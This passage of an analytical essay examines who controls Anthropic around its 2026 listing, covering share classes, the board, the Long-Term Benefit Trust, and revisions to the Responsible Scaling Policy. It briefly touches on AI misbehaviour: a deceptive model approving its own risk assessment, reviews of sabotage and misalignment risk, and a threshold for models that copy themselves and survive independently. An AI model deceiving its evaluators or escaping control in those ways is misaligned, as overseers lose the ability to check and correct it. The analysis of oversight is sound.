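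| Relies on the founders and usually agrees | 10% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Relies on the founders and blocks out of suspicion | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |

The checker has the same legal power in all three rows, but that power loses at least five-sixths of its value without direct access to the evidence. General competence doesn't make up for this, because a checker who always copied the founders would be right 90% of the time but would never stop a mistake.

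The result also depends heavily on C. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of a California bill that would have let the state act against AI companies before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that an agency with no experience building advanced models might do damage. In terms of the formula, Anthropic was warning that q and C would be large. The researcher who thought its leaders underestimated the danger partly agreed. He believed the leaders had sometimes been right when safety-minded staff disagreed with them, and that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, which a veto held by those staff might have prevented.

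If a wrongly blocked release costs only some revenue, C is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and even a clumsy checker is worth having. If it lets a reckless rival take the lead, C might be 80 units instead of 10. The veto of the checker with full access would then be worth 6 − 7.2, or −1.2 units, and Anthropic would be safer without it. With these numbers, the veto breaks even when a mistaken block does about 67 units of harm, two-thirds as much as a bad release. The founders have long argued that it matters a great deal whether careful people stay at the front, so they are likely to estimate C as high. They also own shares that would lose value if a release were blocked, which is a good reason to let someone else estimate C.

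## Who can overrule the founders in law

Nobody can outvote Anthropic's founders at a shareholders' meeting, but the board has the legal power to overrule them, since a board can dismiss a chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill four of the board's seven seats. It needs all four for a majority, and Anthropic's employees may get a vote on one of those seats. In late October 2026, as the company prepared to list its shares, the Trust had filled only three.

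### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's common stock comes in five classes. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
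| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote covers what shareholders normally decide, including shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg notes that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Their majority therefore doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, which is little by the standards of technology founders. Dario Amodei had about 2% of the company before the listing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

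The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting majority. So the earlier investors gave up the power to outvote the founders before the public could buy shares.

Some of the largest investors have no general vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, all of it in Class N. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought more Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

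These companies have other ways to press Anthropic. Several supply its chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as pressure. Still, an executive deciding whether to delay a model might well worry more about missing a revenue target than about losing a shareholder vote.

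### The seven directors

The board had six members and one empty seat in late October. Their names and backgrounds come mostly from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article.

| Director | Background | Who elects the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | President of Anthropic | General vote |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | General vote |
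| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a former Trump White House official | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Empty | | The Trust |

Razavi is the only one of the three who isn't a founder. Before the listing, holders of Anthropic's preferred stock elected her. Now her seat depends on the general vote, so the founders can replace her at an election if they disagree with her. This probably makes her less willing to oppose them.

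The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust chose. No founder sits on it, which helps its independence. Neither member has a background in AI research. But Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the evidence, so he must be used to outside checks that delay a product.

Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles nominations to the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust can elect most of its directors. The Trust is supposed to be a check on the founders, yet its power to elect directors allows a founder to sit on the committee that can object to the Trust's choice of a director.

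### The trustees and their slow start

The Trust currently has four trustees and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026. Chris Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

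Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust as a body with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The present trustees cover the last three well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, was a leading researcher in the field. He left in 2024 to work for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Shah is the only one of the original five who is still a trustee.

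The membership fits Mowshowitz's view that the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general, which may be less of a weakness than it sounds. Stubbs can follow a technical argument, and Bernanke made large decisions quickly on poor evidence during the 2008 financial crisis. Such backgrounds could be better preparation for dismissing a chief executive than years of machine learning research.

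Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The founders can't appoint or remove trustees under this procedure, but they did help select the first group. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Four of the original five trustees have since left, so the founders now influence the membership mostly indirectly, through trustees they helped choose who went on to choose others.

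The Trust was slow to use its power over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the usual ways of holding directors to account all push them towards shareholders' financial interests, even when a company's activities could harm other people. The Trust was meant to counter that pressure. An early version of Anthropic's charter would eventually have given it three of five board seats, and since February 2026 it has had the right to fill four of seven.

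Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, took one of the board seats the Trust fills in 2024. Hastings followed in 2025, and Liddell early in 2026. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed a fourth director, Narasimhan, which gave its appointees a majority of the board, but Kreps resigned in May.

The Trust's directors held a majority for little more than a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong, presumed that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest and urged the Trust to fill the seat. It was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus, about five months after he resigned. In those months the company was arranging its listing and a permanent voting majority for its founders. A body whose main power is to choose directors should treat a missing majority as urgent, though good directors are hard to find and the trustees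 may have been choosing carefully.

### If the trustees wanted Dario Amodei removed

If the trustees wanted to replace Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive, the four of them would first have to agree, and they could split two against two. Even if they agreed, only the board could dismiss him. Anthropic's prospectus denies the Trust any power over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

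The trustees would therefore have to persuade the directors they had chosen. Directors owe their duties to the company and must make up their own minds, so Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might disagree with the trustees. If all three agreed and the other three directors did not, the vote would be tied.

Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie on the board. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote on many questions for as long as the seventh seat stayed empty. But loops notes that he can't use it where he has a conflict of interest, and he clearly has one when the board votes on his job, so a tied motion to dismiss him would fail. If he left the meeting, three of the five remaining directors could dismiss him, because under Delaware's default rule a majority of the directors present decides.

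With a fourth director, the Trust's side would no longer need him to leave. The trustees could try to fill the empty seat with someone who shared their concern. If one of their directors refused to support the dismissal, they could also replace that person and ask the board to vote again. They don't need anyone's permission to do this for three of their four seats.

If Amodei were removed as chief executive, he would not necessarily lose his board seat, which depends on the founders' vote. His sister would still be chair. His replacement would work with six other founders, several of whom run essential parts of the company, and with staff who joined under Amodei. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to reinstate him, since shareholders don't appoint the chief executive, but they could make the job very difficult for his replacement. The dismissal might also be reversed, as Sam Altman's was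 at OpenAI in less than a week.

Even so, this is a full formal check. A fully staffed board could remove the most powerful person at Anthropic without any founder's consent, which shareholders at many founder-controlled companies can't do. The check's main limitation is that dismissal is so drastic. Trustees with a moderate worry, for example that testing has become a little too short, have no equally moderate power. They can only give advice and hope that the possibility of dismissal makes executives take it seriously.

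### If the founders objected to a new director

One of the Trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, when the Trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

The rule covers one of the seven seats, but the Trust has a majority of only one. The table shows the vote counts, assuming that each side votes as a bloc and the other six seats are filled as they are now.

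| The designated seat | The Trust's side | The founders' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director whom the Trust wants | 4 | 3 | The Trust's side wins |
| Empty, because employees rejected the nominee | 3 | 3 | A tie, which the chief executive could usually break under the October charter |
| A director who sides with the founders, and whom employees voted to keep | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |

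The Trust's majority therefore depends on the designated seat. If the founders could keep it empty, that alone would let them win any tied vote that Dario Amodei was free to break. A motion to dismiss him would then fail unless he stood aside or another director changed sides.

The founders can't reject the Trust's choice alone. The nominating committee has to refuse it first, and Daniela Amodei sits on the committee but may not be able to decide its vote by herself. Employees then have to vote to uphold the refusal. The founders hold no Class E stock, which Anthropic reserves for other employees, so they would have to persuade those employees.

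The founders would start with some advantages. Employees know them and have probably never met most of the trustees. Many employees own stock that could lose value if a fight broke out at the top of the company, and all of them work for managers who answer to the founders. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic seems to have written into its rules the employee power that brought Altman back to OpenAI.

Some of Anthropic's staff would probably support a trustee who said the company was becoming careless, which might surprise the founders. If a majority did so after hearing both sides, the founders would find that hard to dismiss.

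The rule doesn't always favour the founders, either. It applies only to nominations and removals by the Trust, so once a strong-minded director has the designated seat, the founders can't use it to push that person out. The trustees' safest course is to fill the seat in a quiet period with someone everybody respects. If Kreps left the designated seat, they have missed several months when they could have done this.

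Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The vote count supports his conclusion, although "overrule" is slightly too strong. The founders and employees can stop the Trust from changing one seat, but they can't choose its other three directors or prevent it from removing the designated director for misconduct.

Frazier called the selection of five trustees for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also not seen any explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. If he is right, the founders and the Trust could go for years without open conflict, because the trustees might not want one or might hear about the decisions too late.

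The more serious of the two worries seems to be that the trustees will never try to use their power. An employee vote would come at the end of a long public quarrel, by which time the trustees would at least have tried. It seems more likely that four people with other jobs would read reassuring reports and renew one another's terms.

### If the founders disagreed among themselves

Any four founders who agree can direct 50.1% of the general vote, even though their own ordinary shares carry less than 13% of the Class A votes. The other three founders can vote their ordinary shares the opposite way, but they cannot outvote that majority.

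Four founders who had lost confidence in Dario Amodei could therefore refuse to re-elect him as a director. They couldn't dismiss him as chief executive, which takes a board vote, but he probably wouldn't keep that job for long after his fellow founders had voted him off the board.

If the founders deadlock, a candidate with 60% of the Class A votes also gets 60% of the founders' special votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. Because there are seven founders, a deadlock requires an abstention, a departure that leaves an even number, or a choice between three or more options.

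The founders would keep some influence even in a deadlock, because together they own a little over a fifth of the Class A stock. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Those votes hardly matter while the founders agree, but they would give him an advantage over the other founders if the decision passed to ordinary shareholders.

Founders in a minority can also go to the trustees, regardless of how many shares they hold. Three founders who thought a model was dangerous, but had failed to convince the other four, would have no power to stop it themselves. They could tell the trustees, who have that power but usually lack the knowledge, exactly what had gone wrong. If Olah or Kaplan told Shah that the chief executive was ignoring an alarming result, that would be much better evidence than anything in a written report.

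The Trust would probably work best in this situation. But that would require a founder willing to go outside the group, and none of the seven has publicly done so in more than five years.

### If the founders left

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网.

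Before the founders' control ends, departures would concentrate it in fewer people. According to Popular AI, a majority of the continuing founders decides how to use the 50.1% voting share. If four of the seven left, two of the remaining three could direct the whole share, and those two might be Dario and Daniela Amodei. Each departure would leave the voting power unchanged but make it less likely that some founders would correct the others. If the successors whom the founders can confidentially name counted as founders for this purpose, the share could outlast most of the people whose judgement was the reason for creating it.

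If it does end, the holders of Class A stock would elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. An investor might therefore need up to three years to replace the shareholders' three directors. Staggered terms were once a common defense against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect every director annually, which makes them more responsive to shareholders.

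Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He is right about the vote count, since the trustees would choose a majority of the directors and no group of shareholders would be entitled to a majority of its own. For anyone worried that Anthropic will stop prioritizing safety when its founders leave, this is the best feature of the structure, because it gives future control of the company to trustees who own no stock.

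It also removes the only comparable power inside the company. Neither shareholders nor the public would elect the trustees, who would choose directors and their own successors. If the Trust drifted from the company's mission, it would be about as hard to correct as founders who did the same.

### Can anyone abolish the Trust?

Some critics of Anthropic suspected early on that the Trust was powerless. The company had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't said how large. If the threshold was low and Amazon and Google had votes, investors could have abolished the Trust as soon as they disliked its decisions.

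The charter turned out to be stricter than the critics feared. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post that examined an early version, quoted two ways for shareholders to reach the threshold. One required 85% of the general voting power, leaving out the Trust's own share. The other required large majorities of three groups at once:

- the founders' voting stock;
- at least half of the Series A preferred stock, which Anthropic sold to early investors;
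- at least three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock.

Changing the Trust by amending the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, this meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. The post's author considered all this mildly good news. Amazon and Google turned out to hold no voting shares, which ruled out the most worrying version of the theory.

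The rules have since changed. According to 凤凰网, the Trust now continues until ordinary shareholders vote by 85% to end it, or until the trustees decide to wind it up and the board approves. If the 85% counts only ordinary voting shares, the founders can currently block a shareholder vote to end the Trust, because they own about 22% of those shares. They could not win such a vote alone, since they would also need roughly four-fifths of the remaining votes.

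The founders' pledges could change this. If they gave away 80% of their stock and the recipients voted independently, the founders would keep only about 4.5% of the votes. Outside investors could then reach the 85% needed to abolish the Trust without the founders' support. Abolition would still be difficult, because those investors would have to agree almost unanimously and many small investors never vote. But a founder who wants to protect the Trust has a reason to care who votes the donated shares.

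A quick revolt by investors, which critics first worried about, now looks unlikely. The Trust's record is more worrying. Even though nobody abolished it, one resignation and a long delay left it without a majority for most of 2026.

Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission getting hold of the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak by itself because the new holder could choose most of the directors, and the public has no obvious way to sue them for neglecting that purpose.

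### The agreements behind the Trust

The charter doesn't contain all the rules. A separate Trust Agreement governs the trustees, and the Trust is apparently also party to a Voting Agreement. Neither agreement was public in early October 2026. loops thought the Voting Agreement could conceivably require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which would leave it less freedom of choice than it appears to have. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately and thought the company might do so as part of the listing.

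Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. It also said the Trust could block important decisions. This might work through the charter that loops read, which requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then try to stop the action through their directors, but they will succeed only if those directors have the votes.

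In the prospectus it filed four days after that article, Anthropic explained how trustees take office, how long they serve and how the Trust can end. The full agreement matters for more awkward questions, such as how many trustees must agree before the Trust removes a director, what happens if they split evenly, and who can amend the agreement without a shareholder vote.

Anthropic has said that the company can take the trustees to court to enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This may be ordinary Delaware practice, relevant only if the trustees break their own rules. But it leaves enforcement to the company that the trustees are supposed to check and to its large, long-standing investors. Both would be more likely to complain about trustees who interfered too much than about trustees who did nothing.

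## Who decides on a model, and who can rewrite the rules

Under Anthropic's own rules, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 and probably still holds the post. The board and the Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards, so the trustees' power to choose directors has little direct effect on any particular model.

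These rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

### From risk assessment to release

The main procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to Risk Reports, not to individual models. In a Risk Report, the company describes its safeguards and the dangers of its models, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It has to publish one every three to six months.

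| Step | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and draft | Anthropic's own specialists | Choose the evidence and write the argument |
| Comments | Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders | Object, but not block |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and decide on release or further development |
| Notification | Board and Trust | Read the decision, the report and the internal comments |
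| Outside review, in some cases | A reviewer whom the Trust has approved | Publish criticism, but not block |

Directors and trustees receive the employees' comments as well as the report, so they can see whether anyone objected. That is much better than a summary by the executives. But by then Amodei and Kaplan have already decided, and a director who disagrees has to persuade the board to reverse the decision.

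Anthropic releases many models between Risk Reports. It published one report on 14 August 2026, for example, and released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. If such a model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the RSP requires the company to publish an analysis of its risks. This can go in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployments, but the RSP doesn't require a round of internal comments on each one or a separate notice to the board. Anthropic may do both anyway, and it must brief the Trust regularly.

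In one situation, the trustees have a veto of their own and don't have to work through directors. Anthropic might conclude that its models are dangerous but add little to a danger its rivals have already created. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

This veto is a real formal check on one of the most worrying decisions the company could make. But it applies only if the executives acknowledge that they are relying on the argument. If they sincerely but wrongly believe the danger is low, they don't need anyone's approval, so the veto would miss the honest errors that matter most.

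Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could dramatically speed up AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this a high bar. The Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report.

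Anthropic has voluntarily sought outside reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, where Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 doing such research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. When METR (2026) published its findings in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review probably improved the company's reasoning, but Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for about three months.

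Reviewers also depend on Anthropic's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of the August report or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. They published the review 67 days after the report came out, too late to affect a release but early enough to affect the next one.

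### A founder as Responsible Scaling Officer

Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer before Kaplan, so at least two officers in a row have been founders. The RSP doesn't name the current officer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from early 2026, lists the chief science officer among those who could veto big advances in capability. The policy gives that role to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which suggests that Kaplan was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer.

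The officer approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure that safety work has enough resources. He also interprets the policy, receives reports of breaches and proposes changes to the rules. As the officer, Kaplan can largely judge for himself whether a release complies with the RSP.

Banks often separate the head of risk from the people who make deals, because a person who has worked on a deal for months will want it to go through. Kaplan helps lead the research that produces the models, so he has the same reason to want them released, and his shares lose value if a delay disappoints investors. He and Amodei also share a history and many beliefs, so their agreement that a model is safe counts for less than two independent opinions.

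But a founder has one large advantage in the job, which is greater freedom to refuse the chief executive. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the officer make the decision, with no rule for what happens if they disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, so the officer could stop a release that Amodei wanted. The RSP also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. An outsider might hesitate to veto the person who could probably fire them. Kaplan has a vote in the founders' company and doesn't need the salary, so he risks less by saying no.

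An independent officer whom only the Trust could dismiss would also have job security. Without that protection, replacing Kaplan with a hired compliance officer might well weaken the veto.

### Safety teams and reports of breaches

The RSP gives no safety team at Anthropic the power to stop a release alone. The Stress-Testing Team comes closest to an internal opposition. Anthropic asked this team and METR to review its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and published both reviews (Anthropic, 2025). For a later report, Anthropic gave the team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

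Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers the review process models go through before the company uses them internally. It includes Claude's review of the assessment of whether models like Claude might cause harm. Such a review is useful mainly if it finds a mistake, since a deceptive model would also call the assessment sound.

The safety teams may have more influence than their formal powers give them. If the Stress-Testing Team wrote that a model was unsafe, the executives would have to send the objection to the directors and trustees. At least 200 employees would also have the full report. Amodei and Kaplan could still release the model, but they would have trouble claiming later that nobody had warned them.

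Before July 2026, all employees with ordinary clearance could read the unredacted Risk Reports. They now get versions with a few redactions, and the company promises the full text to at least 200 people, about 4% of its more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people who can check the executives' reasoning against all the evidence.

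Employees who think Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose from at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to correct a confirmed breach and to protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board gets an update every quarter and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public.

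If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. It also doesn't require the director to be a non-founder, so Dario Amodei could be the director who receives a complaint about Kaplan, though that would be strange.

Anthropic has improved these protections since the dispute over its severance agreements. The RSP now forbids agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that such a clause exists. In February 2026, Anthropic added more ways to report and an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). It published the updated reporting policy in March.

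The larger weakness is that little counts as a breach. If the specialists write a report, colleagues comment on it, and Amodei and Kaplan then approve a dangerous model by mistake, everyone has followed the rules. An employee can say the decision was wrong but has no violation to report. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but it covers whether the company followed the procedure, not whether the decisions were good.

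Even a clear safeguard can fail for a long time without outsiders knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case from the August Risk Report. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations with the models. The filters were still off for those conversations when Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026.

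Contractors are probably much less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the lapse may have done no harm. Anthropic also disclosed it, which a company determined to protect its image would have been unlikely to do. Mowshowitz thought the August report was a moderately good sign overall because it revealed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept private, though he said this assumed the company hadn't left out the worst of them.

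### Was the board a third line of defence?

In 2024 Sam Bowman, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, described the board as the company's third line of defence. In corporate risk management, where the phrase comes from, the people who do the work are the first line, specialists who oversee their risks are the second, and independent reviewers are the third. In Bowman's account, the board, supported by the Trust and outside partners, offered a view from people who hadn't made or carried out the company's plans. It was also ultimately responsible for approving major decisions such as releasing a new frontier model.

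A critic replied that this was misleading. The board then consisted of two Anthropic executives, one investor and one other person. Dario Amodei had clearly helped make the plans that the board was supposed to judge independently. The Trust could choose some directors, but the critic pointed out that it lacked AI safety expertise and that the board held the real power.

Bowman's defender thought it fairer to judge the board as it would be from November 2024, when the Trust would be entitled to choose three of five directors and the chief executive would be the only member from management. The critic answered that the Trust was already behind. It had gained the right to fill one seat in autumn 2023 but waited until May 2024 to do so, and it hadn't yet filled a second seat that became available in July.

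The critic turned out to be right about the delay. The Trust's appointees first became a majority about 17 months after the date Bowman's defender had in mind. Daniela Amodei also stayed on the board.

Bowman's account also fits poorly with the written rules. The October 2024 version of the RSP, adopted soon afterwards, had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The board may have approved releases in practice, and it could always have overruled Amodei. But a board that is only told of decisions has to notice a problem and challenge the decision before it can stop anything, while a board whose approval is required can ask for more evidence and wait.

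### The promise to pause

Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model is about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards aren't ready.

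People inside and outside the company took this as a firm promise, even though the RSP allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay cites a critic who remembers employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast.

Every version of the rules has needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it. The trustees must have a chance to comment but don't have to agree, so the board could remove even the trustees' veto over risky models. The trustees could respond by replacing directors.

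**October 2024.** The second version kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it made many of the tests less exact:

| Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive assessments at least every three months | Every six months, though sooner after a large increase in computing power |
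| Tests specified in advance, with the board's approval | An argument that the model is far enough from the danger threshold |
| A fixed safety margin, equal to six times the model's scale | An informal estimate of how quickly capabilities might grow |
| Stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive independently | More testing at that point, and faster preparation of safeguards |

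Anthropic said that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over good ones, and that fixed methods soon went out of date. It also thought nobody could yet calculate a reliable safety margin. Not every change loosened the policy, since the new version added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week. It objected that Anthropic had replaced measurable limits with descriptions that outsiders had to take on trust. The objection seems right even if Anthropic's scientific reasons for the change were also right. An outsider can check whether a company missed a three-month deadline, but can hardly check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

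Anthropic also admitted to four shortfalls in the policy's first year. One set of tests was three days late, another used different tasks from those in the policy, some lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and one area of testing wasn't designed to establish the safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the rule. That is sensible when a rule is bad, but a company that does it regularly will improve its compliance record even if its conduct stays the same.

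In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two. It also abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. But the promise had required Anthropic to agree on the tests before there was a finished model that someone wanted to sell.

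The May change was a much smaller edit. Anthropic's next security standard, ASL-3, had required protection against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government. From 14 May, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

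The company argued that biological attacks would probably come from some of its many users getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. So few employees could steal one, it said, that protecting against them wouldn't reduce the risk much. Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the rule just before it had to comply. A rule restrains a company only when following it is inconvenient. Even a good argument is less convincing when it is made that week, particularly when the people who have to meet the standard also propose changes to it.

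Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. The policy also separated what Anthropic planned to do from what it thought the whole industry should do.

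The current version still has promises about delay, but they depend on other companies. The first three rows below are in the policy, and the last one follows from them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
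| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The founders usually describe the situation in the last row when they explain why Anthropic has to stay at the front. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and clarified in April that it remained free to do so, though any company has that freedom.

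Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. The people who proposed, drafted and approved the policy therefore had unusually close ties. Karnofsky thought the old requirements distorted some of the company's safety work. He also conceded that people could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

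Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI found this argument largely persuasive. It saw no reduction in Anthropic's existing safeguards and thought a realistic policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it warned that other companies that had copied the RSP might now weaken their own policies.

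*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company was growing so fast that almost any later change would have come at a higher valuation. Stronger evidence comes from a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause, where the probability fell with each revision, from about a third to 2%.

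Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". So it removed the promise before the promise had been tested. Removing it openly was more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But the people bound by the rule were the ones who decided it was unrealistic, and they didn't need any outsider's consent.

Anthropic replaced the policy as it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of the old thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the dangers of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on this risk anyway, as it had promised when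 it released an earlier model.

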